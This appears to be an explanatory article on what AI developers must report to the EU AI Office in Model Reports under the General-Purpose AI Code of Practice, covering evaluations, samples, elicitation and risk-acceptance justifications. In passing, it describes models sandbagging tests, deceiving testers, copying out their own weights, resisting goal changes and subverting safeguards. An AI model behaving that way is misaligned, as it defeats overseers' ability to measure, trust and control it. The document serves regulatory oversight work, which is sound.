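# What companies must report to the EU AI Office about model evaluations under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

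## What is a Safety and Security Model Report, and who must write one?

A Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") is a document that the developer of a very capable AI model sends to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such developers. In it the developer describes the model, gives the results of its safety tests, identifies any outside testers and explains why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that has signed it, or only its Safety and Security chapter, is a "Signatory" and must produce a Model Report when it places a model "with systemic risk" on the EU market.

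The Code is based on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. The Act determines which models are covered.

### Which models the law covers

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, sets out duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, which the AI Office can request. It must also inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

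Heavier duties apply when the model has systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of firms and users that depend on the model. The market impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

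Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

A model's capabilities are hard to establish in advance, and their full range may become clearer only once the model is on the market (*Recital 111*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Act therefore uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) in total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach this threshold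 in less than twelve days.

A company can contest the presumption by showing from its model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used, according to the summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* places this procedure in Article 52, which also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training computation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. It can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, though the figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

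The duties fall on the provider, the body that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to models used in a company's own AI systems and to models that run internal processes essential to a service for others. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An open-source licence does not remove these duties, because the Article 53 exception for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk.

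### What the law requires and what a Signatory adds

*Article 55* of the Act places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
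- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

They must also notify the European Commission that they have such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Those duties do not include the term "Model Report". Under the Act alone, a provider must send the Commission a notification, report serious incidents and hand over technical documentation when the AI Office asks for it. It does not routinely have to submit its test results with each new model.

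The four duties in Article 55 are also very general, with no list of dangers to test for and no standard for how thorough the tests must be. Article 56 addresses this by directing the AI Office to encourage codes of practice covering the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers should assess, manage and document systemic risks. The AI Office must also aim to have participants in the codes report regularly on the measures they have taken and the outcomes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives Articles 55(1) and 56(5) as the legal basis for the Model Report.

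Each Commitment in the chapter states a duty, the Measures under it set out how to meet that duty, and the Appendices add technical detail. Commitment 7 covers the Model Report, and Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents.

A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 in several ways. Following a European harmonised standard gives it a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator assumes it complies with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya), which the Commission assesses. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises Signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods offer.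 The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

The Code's first specific objective recognises that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore receive a Model Report with something under every heading and still find that the testing behind it fell short of Article 55. A Signatory that misses a Measure has broken its commitment, but it seems that this alone need not breach the Act, which accepts other adequate means of compliance.

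The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, restates that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. A company therefore files its Model Report with the Commission's AI Office rather than in each of the 27 member states, though some serious-incident reports also go to national authorities. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

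The safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models have systemic risk. Many Signatories may never train such a model, so signing the Code does not by itself oblige a company to write a Model Report under Commitment 7.

### Four layers of paper

The Model Report is one of four kinds of document that the chapter calls for, and it makes most sense beside the other three.

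The Safety and Security Framework ("the Framework") is a company-wide document that sets out, before any particular release, how a Signatory assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. It defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do, and describes in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. It estimates when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. It also allocates responsibility for risk inside the company and explains whether outside actors, including governments, have a say in decisions to proceed. The AI Office gets access to an unredacted copy.

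The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. For example, if the Framework defines a tier for help with biological weapons, the Model Report contains the test results that place the model above or below that tier and describes the safeguards in place. A Signatory may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain the risk assessment of one without the others. Signatories send the Model Report, like the Framework, to the AI Office, with only the redactions that national security laws require.

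A Signatory must also keep a third layer of documentation, which it gives to the AI Office only on request. For at least ten years after the model reaches the market, it must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. It must also be able to produce a record of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. This documentation differs from the Model Report partly in its level of detail. For instance, the report contains only a "high-level" account of the architecture.

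The fourth layer is a public summary of the Framework and of the Model Report. A Signatory publishes it only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive material from it.

### What goes into the Model Report

| Measure | Contents |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, uses and versions, and how the company intends it to behave |
| 7.2 | Why the company judged the risk acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, and how it decided to proceed |
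| 7.3 | Risks and evaluation results; safety and security mitigations; development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers; reasons for the choice of evaluators, or for having none |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risk landscape |

**Description and specification (7.1).** The Signatory first describes the model's architecture, training method and data, and how these differ from those of the Signatory's other models on the market. It then describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. Affordances come from the model's setting, such as its access to tools, computing power or physical systems.

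The description of how people use the model must include its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A company must therefore disclose if it lets one model write training code for its successor or check another model's behaviour. The Signatory also describes each version that it uses or puts on the market, and how the safeguards and risks differ between them. These differences matter because, for risk purposes, the Code's Safety and Security chapter generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together make up the risk, including widely used ones and advanced ones with few or no safeguards.

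The last part of 7.1 is a specification of how the company intends the model to operate. It covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. A link to a published specification is enough, but a company that keeps its system prompt private has to provide it some other way. The specification helps an official reading a test transcript tell whether odd behaviour was a failure or intended.

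**The four specified risks.** Much of Measure 7.3 consists of results for each systemic risk. A Signatory identifies some of these risks itself, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and must describe how it did so. Four others are on the list for every model:

1. *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).* The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or use such weapons.
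2. *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and a model creating or improving AI systems on its own.
3. *Cyber offence.* The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure, through such means as automated discovery of vulnerabilities.
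4. *Harmful manipulation.* The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A company must include each of these risks, even if it concludes that its model adds little to it. The company has more discretion over dangers outside the list, such as discrimination, because it first decides whether they are systemic for this model.

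**Security mitigations (7.3, point 3).** Security mitigations protect the model itself, whereas safety mitigations limit what it does for users. The main thing to protect is the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can use the model without the company's monitoring. The Signatory first reports its Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out, and "non-state external threats". The chapter's glossary describes the latter as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to EUR 1 million, who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The glossary has no matching definition for a state intelligence service, and a Signatory has to include one only if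 it counts as another "expected" attacker, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

The Signatory then describes all its security mitigations and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Appendix 4 sets the baseline, which includes a registry of every device that stores the parameters, encryption of at least 256-bit security, a review at least every six months of who has access, and background checks on staff who could access unreleased parameters. A Signatory may replace a listed practice with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in the report. None of this applies to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

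This part makes the Model Report attractive to attackers, since it describes a company's defences in one document. A Signatory may send the report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act cover what it sends.

**Plans for the next six months (7.3, point 4).** The Signatory gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further, including other AI models. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and any new safeguards it intends to add for them. Under the recitals, the AI Office will treat information about future business activities as subject to change, so these plans are not promises. They still give officials some warning of which current test results are likely to go out of date first.

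**Changes to the risk landscape (7.5).** The last Measure concerns effects beyond the model in the report. The drafters give four examples:

- scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, computing power and performance) that suggest new ways to improve capabilities
- new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capabilities
- information about whether safeguards still work, for instance that the model's written-out reasoning has become harder for people to read
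- training techniques that make it materially easier to train one model across many separate sites.

A model that is quite safe in itself can still belong here, because the technique behind it could let many other developers build something dangerous more cheaply. Such techniques are also among the things a company would least like its competitors to know. The information may also affect the law's computation threshold. If a Signatory found a way to get the same capabilities from a tenth of the computation, fewer models of that strength would cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission would have a reason to use its power under Article 51 to change it.

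## What must the report say about how the model was tested and what was found?

Most of the evidence in a Model Report falls under two points of Measure 7.3. Under point 1(e), the company describes how it evaluated the model and gives the results. Under point 1(f), it adds samples of the raw inputs and outputs from the tests.

A model evaluation is any test of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Measure 3.2 gives examples, including question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). It also lists human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. "Model organisms" are models that researchers give a fault in order to study it, and proxy tests stand in for questions about classified material. The company chooses methods that suit the model and the risk, so its Model Report may describe tests that nobody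 outside the company has seen. The company must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model in search of behaviour that nobody predicted.

### Results, tasks, scores and comparisons

Point 1(e) first requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". A company cannot submit only its reassuring results, although it makes the first judgement about which results are relevant. Read literally, point 1(e) also covers the quick automated tests that signatories run during development if they help to explain a risk, even though Measure 1.2 exempts these tests from the quality standard for full evaluations. A sudden rise in a hacking score halfway through training would seem to belong in the report, even if the test was crude.

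Along with the results, the company describes how it ran each evaluation, what tests and tasks were involved, how it scored them, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare. The Code doesn't list the details each description should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, with 28 criteria for public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria give a good idea of what an informative answer to each item would contain.

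STREAM covers how the company ran an evaluation, including the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score low even if it knows the answers.

For the tasks, the report covers the number of questions, an example with an answer, and the threat that the test relates to. Labeling a benchmark "biology" gives little information about that threat. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological questions, most benchmarks do not separate catastrophic risks from dual-use research or harmless knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found a similar problem in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe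 its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 gave results on a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan.

The scoring method can affect a result more than the choice of model. Reed and colleagues compared two sets of scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so there was no sign of progress. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, which a reader of the system card alone could not have known.

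The number of attempts has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the public documents of eight developers, lists OpenAI's hacking exercises for GPT-5 under "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 10% of its single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@12 score is 72%. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use in a Model Report without its definition.

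Finally, the company must compare the scores with human baselines "where applicable", across versions of the model and across evaluation settings. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. It clearly beat them, but readers could learn little from that about how dangerous it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They point out that their comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts had answered the harder format. The phrase "where applicable" also lets a company argue that no meaningful human comparison exists. STREAM requires a developer that has no human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison, but the Code does not.

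### The quality standard behind the results

Describing a poor test in full does not improve it, so Appendix 3.1 also requires the evaluations themselves to have "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary in the European Commission's text of the chapter breaks this down into three properties.

- *Internal validity* means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them. A company might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, or proof that the test questions did not leak into the training data.
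- *External validity* means that results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A company might document the test environment and the ways in which it differs from the real world.
- *Reproducibility* means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. Independent reproduction would show this, as would securely giving the AI Office the evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques.

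Improving one of these properties can weaken another. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but its questions are more likely to end up in training data, which damages internal validity. A study with people in a real laboratory is closer to real-world conditions but very hard to repeat. The glossary lists ways a company "may" show each property, but none is compulsory. Two Signatories can therefore claim internal validity on quite different evidence. Point 1(e) does not explicitly mention confidence intervals or a number of runs.

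Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities. A company can give the model more time to reason, better prompts or access to tools. It can also train the model further (fine-tuning) or add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes and retry. The techniques must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going "beyond best practice". They must keep down the risk of under-elicitation, where testers fail to get the best out of the model, and the risk of deception by the model, including sandbagging, where it recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability.

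Sandbagging is much harder to rule out than weak prompting, because the low score looks the same in both cases. The glossary suggests some aids, such as reasoning traces that evaluators can read and techniques that measure how well a model can evade oversight. Comparing versions may also help. If a model scores worse than its predecessor on dangerous biology but better on everything else, the company needs to explain the drop. None of this proves that a model showed its full ability, so a careful entry would list the testers' checks and what each could have caught.

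The appendix also sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, and they must match the context in which people are likely to use the model. That context includes any product integration the company is planning or considering. It also includes integrations of similar models that the company knows about, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, if coding assistants already give rival models a command line, a hacking test without command-line access would not meet the second minimum.

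The rule on misuse actors has a weakness because the company writes the risk scenarios itself, under Measure 2.2, and so influences how hard it has to test. If its biological scenario features a well-funded group that can fine-tune models, its testers must fine-tune as well, but if it features one person with an ordinary chat account, a few rounds of prompting may be enough. An official checking the elicitation therefore needs to read the scenario first and ask whether it leaves out a plausible attacker.

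Companies' published accounts of elicitation were uneven when the Future of Life Institute compared them with Appendix 3.2 in November 2025. Anthropic described using tools, iterative prompting and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which do not refuse requests, in its tests on biological and other weapons. Google DeepMind gave the time budgets for its machine-learning research tests as 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in either case. OpenAI named its techniques but did not specify which evaluations most of them applied to. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done the work without publishing it, but the gap suggests that some developers would have to write this part of a Model Report from scratch.

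### An invented biology test, from raw result to report entry

In this made-up example, a company has a private set of 120 questions about finding faults in virology experiments. Each question offers several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones. The company runs the set ten times in each of three configurations, which gives 1,200 attempts per configuration. It also pays 24 virologists to answer some of the same questions, and they get 36% right.

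| Configuration | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release version, safeguards on, no tools | 312 | 480 | 408 | 26% |
| Helpful-only version, no tools | 480 | 708 | 12 | 40% |
| Helpful-only version with better prompts, literature search and longer reasoning | 600 | 594 | 6 | 50% |

A thin entry might read:

> The model scored 26% on an internal virology benchmark, below the expert baseline of 36%. This indicates that the model does not provide expert-level assistance.

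Every figure in the entry is accurate, but the entry is still misleading. As the first row of the table shows, the model refused a third of the questions, and the company counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Of the questions it answered, the model got 39% right. The entry presents a measure of the safeguards as a measure of knowledge. It also doesn't include "all results", because the company has two higher scores that it has not reported.

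An adequate entry would cover each item:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| How the company ran the test | Ten runs of all 120 questions in each of three configurations. The helpful-only version differs from the release version only in its training to refuse. |
| Tests and tasks | Private questions on finding faults in virology experiments, relevant to a scenario in which a small group without specialist training seeks laboratory advice. The test involves no physical laboratory work. |
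| Scoring | An answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no others. A script does the marking. Refusals count as wrong, and the table gives their number separately. |
| Elicitation | Four rounds of prompt revision after testers had read the failures, a literature search tool, and ten times the default reasoning budget. No fine-tuning, because the group in the scenario lacks the skill and money for it. |
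| Comparisons | 26%, 40% and 50% in the three configurations, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 59% for the highest. The virologists, all with doctorates, scored 36% in the same format with internet access. |
| Samples | Five random attempts from each configuration, with full inputs and outputs, and two further transcripts that changed the testers' view of the risk. |

This entry instead supports the conclusion that the test cannot rule out expert-level advice, because the model beat the experts by 14 percentage points with full elicitation. The model may still be acceptable to release, because the test is a partial proxy for real laboratory work and the safeguards may hold, but the company has to argue that separately.

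The adequate entry also gives an official something to dispute, such as whether the group in the scenario could afford fine-tuning. The company calculated the interval using the 120 questions as the sample, because ten runs of the same question are not independent. Treating all 1,200 attempts as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 47% to 53%, greatly overstating the precision of the result.

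STREAM goes beyond point 1(e) by giving full credit only to a developer that states which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it fixed them before running the test. In the example, a company that had set the threshold at 36% in advance could not easily raise it to 60% after seeing a score of 50%.

### What five samples can reveal

Point 1(f) requires a Signatory to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. These may be short answers or "trajectories", the step-by-step records of a model working through a longer task. The Signatory must also supply any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not among the random samples. These requirements go well beyond public practice, since Reed and colleagues found no example question in any of the three system cards they checked.

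Samples let an official see problems that don't show up in a score. A transcript can show that the model refused, that a tool crashed, that the marking script rejected a correct answer, or that the question was much easier than its description suggested. Five samples are more likely to show a common problem than a rare one. If a problem occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

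| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that five samples show it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five samples are therefore likely to reveal a large fault. In the invented test, the release version refused 34% of the questions, so there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five samples is a refusal. An official who received the thin entry with its samples would probably have noticed the problem.

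Five random samples can easily miss less common faults. If a fault affects 45% of runs, all five samples will miss it about 5% of the time, so an official who sees five normal transcripts can be confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 45% of runs.

The harm from missing a rare outcome depends on what the test measures. A crash in 1% of runs can lower an average score by at most one percentage point, so missing it does little harm. But when a test measures propensities, even a rare behavior can be an important finding. If a model deceives its testers in 1% of runs, five samples will miss it 19 times out of 20, yet with millions of users the deception would occur constantly.

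Because the requirement applies to each evaluation, faults that affect all of them are easier to detect. Suppose a company uses the same software for 12 evaluations and provides five samples from each. If the software fails in 10% of runs, the 60 samples would almost certainly include a failure. If it fails in 1% of runs, the chance would be 45%. Samples from other evaluations don't help reveal a fault confined to one.

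The AI Office also has to trust that the samples are random, because the company draws them and point 1(f) does not require it to explain how. The company could remove most of the doubt by describing how it drew the samples and fixing the random seed (the number that determines which runs the computer picks) before it looks at the results.

### When the AI Office asks for more

The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples from a relevant evaluation, and the Signatory has committed to supply them. The text does not define "sufficiently large", set a maximum, or require the Office to give a reason, but officials could reasonably use the calculation above to choose a number. If they already have five samples, they need 24 more to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of runs, or 294 more for one that affects 1%.

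This makes it easier to defend starting with only five samples from every evaluation. The first report stays short enough that people will read it, and officials can ask for hundreds of samples where the risk is serious. A company that has kept its logs can send 294 more question-and-answer records with very little effort.

This arrangement depends on officials knowing when to ask for a larger sample. Rare faults require one because five samples usually miss them. If the Office waits for a suspicious transcript before asking, it will mostly ask about problems it could already see. It would do better to request large samples routinely for tests of deception and similar propensities, even when the first five look fine. Reading them would take a lot of work, since 299 trajectories from long tasks could run to many thousands of pages.

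The request also has to arrive while the material still exists. Under Measure 10.1, a Signatory must keep documentation for ten years that describes every evaluation conducted under the chapter, "including their results and strategies". Point 1(e) of the Model Report covers only results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a test that the company judged irrelevant and left out of the report should still appear in this documentation, where an official can question that judgement later.

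The rules are looser for the record of key decisions and the reasons for them. A Signatory doesn't have to keep this record in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. The text does not say how long the Signatory must keep it.

Neither Measure explicitly requires a company to keep its raw transcripts. A Signatory that deleted them could still have a detailed description of an evaluation, but it could not supply 299 random samples from it. It could rerun the test, but the new outputs would be evidence about the rerun, not the original evaluation, and the old version of the model might no longer be available. The commitment to supply samples on request seems to imply that companies should keep their logs, but the Code would be clearer if it stated this.

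### Common topics without a common format

A Signatory could address every heading in point 1(e) and still produce reports that officials cannot compare. For example, it might write under elicitation that it used "prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning where relevant", without saying what the testers did in any particular test.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report of October 2026 from a research organisation that works on AI policy, makes this objection for biological risk. It argues that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and communicate them to the AI Office. It identifies three challenges for oversight:

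1. Evaluations are hard to compare across providers, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.
2. Evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release. Other settings, such as trusted access programmes that give vetted users a less restricted model, get less consistent attention.
3. Officials have limited sight of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings before and after release.

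Point 1(e) makes results hard to compare because it doesn't require particular units, a baseline or a set format for the model's answers. Public system cards that predate the Code show the problem. All three that Reed and colleagues studied included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human baseline and no confidence intervals. Pooling the best reporting from all three cards, Reed and colleagues found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly met, yet no single evaluation in the Gemini card met more than five. Confidential Model Reports under the Code may be fuller.

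Some judgements of risk may depend on comparing models across companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a biological risk tier based on such a comparison. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each treated their model as possibly dangerous as a precaution. Under the sample tier, a new model with similar scores on biological benchmarks counts as dangerous too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. The Code does not prescribe this approach, but a company that adopted it would need scores from tests run in the same way. As the o3 example shows, a change of answer format could be enough to cause a model to be misclassified.

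The challenge about trusted access is less about the wording, because a Signatory already has to describe the versions it offers, and point 1(e) requires it to compare scores across versions and settings. A company that gave vetted biologists a model with fewer safeguards and reported only on the public version would not be following the text. The challenge about monitoring mostly concerns other parts of the chapter, which cover surveillance after release and serious incidents.

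GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Two of these areas are directly about reporting test results. One is a standardised format for reporting biological uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it. The other is reports on how well safeguards perform against misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* had already concluded in June 2026 that there was no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The other three areas are testing for trusted access, processes for monitoring and incidents after release, and a named response for each capability threshold. GovAI accepts that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code, so officials could not demand them all today.

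There is a fair case for the Code's flexibility. The four specified risks need very different evidence, and a form designed for virology questions would not suit a study of manipulation or a simulated cyber-attack. Benchmarks also go out of date, as the easier virology format did. If the Code had fixed that format in 2025, companies could have gone on filing comparable but uninformative scores. A fixed form also encourages companies to do only what the form requires, which would fit poorly with an obligation to use state-of-the-art methods. Under the recitals, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a single standard for every model would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter.

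These are good reasons not to prescribe the tests, but much weaker reasons not to prescribe what a company must report about the tests it chooses. McCaslin and colleagues compare their standard, STREAM, with the CONSORT guidelines in medicine, which set out what researchers must report about a clinical trial and leave the choice of treatment to them. A developer can satisfy STREAM with any chemical or biological benchmark, and the standard does not cover how good the evaluation was. The burden also looks modest. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and their three-page template might even save time for staff who write these documents shortly before a release.

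STREAM would need changes before it could serve as the form for Model Reports. It covers only benchmarks in one field and leaves out red-teaming and human uplift studies, which are often more informative about danger. It is also a first version, and revisions are expected. Because it is meant for public documents, it lets developers withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. The AI Office receives the Model Report in confidence and almost unredacted, so developers would rarely have the same reason to leave out details.

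It seems most sensible to require a short list of facts for each type of evaluation: the version tested, the safeguards active, the number of questions and runs, the scoring rule, the elicitation methods for that particular test, the baseline and the uncertainty. Companies could still choose their own tests and add other information they thought useful. Officials could then tell when two scores were comparable, although scores on different benchmarks still would not be. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*, so the Office could agree such a list with all of them fairly quickly. The chairs also wanted the Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, and that guidance would be a natural place for the list.

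Officials may also get a common measure by running their own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI is also a member, and staff of both SecureBio and GovAI helped to write STREAM, so the main advocates of standardised reporting have some stake in the matter, though that does not make them wrong about the reports. If the AI Office ran the same biology test on every provider's model, it could compare its results with each company's and see whether the company's elicitation had fallen short.

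## How must a company justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable?

A test score does not settle whether a company may release a model. If a model can break into 14% of the computer networks in a simulation, somebody still has to decide whether that is too many. A Signatory explains this decision under Measure 7.2, where it provides:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin, which is its allowance for uncertainty
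- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how it decided to proceed, including any influence from outside actors and evaluators.

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may continue to develop a model, make it available or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must deal with the problem before proceeding. It may have to hold the model back, restrict its licence, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. Neither Measure 4.1 nor Measure 4.2 mentions the model's benefits, so a company that wanted to weigh benefits against risks would have to include this in its own criteria and justify it there.

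### From a scenario to a decision

The justification rests on a series of steps, which the chapter spreads over several Measures.

| Step | What the Signatory does | Measure | Place in the Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes how the harm could come about | 2.2 | 7.3, point 1 |
| Evaluation | Tests what the model could contribute to the harm | 3.2 | 7.3, point 1(e) |
| Risk model | Sets out the pathway from the model to the harm | 3.3 | 7.3, point 1(c) |
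| Estimate | States the probability and severity of the harm | 3.4 | 7.3, point 1(d) |
| Comparison | Compares the model with risk tiers, allowing a safety margin | 4.1 | 7.2, point 1 |
| Decision | Proceeds, or stops and adds safeguards | 4.2 | 7.2, point 3 |

The company can express its risk estimate in many ways. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of acceptable formats: a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. However, the estimation methods must be at least state of the art, so a single word may not be acceptable if better methods exist for that risk.

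Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation). For risks that it identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

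The estimate is about harm in the world, while a tier may be only about what the model can do. The company has to connect the two by justifying in its Framework how using the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. For example, if the Framework says that a model below a certain hacking score is safe enough, the company needs a reason to believe that such models cause little harm.

The company must reach a conclusion about the overall systemic risk as well as each individual risk. A model just under the limit on each of the four specified risks could still pose an unacceptable overall risk. The Code does not prescribe a way to add up risks as different as a hospital cyber-attack and election manipulation, so this part of the justification will probably rely on judgement.

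### How large a safety margin?

The Code sets no figure for the safety margin, only that it must be appropriate for the risk and take account of three sources of uncertainty:

1. The risk itself may change. For example, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be wrong. Testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
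3. The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents them or turns them off, or because the model itself subverts them.

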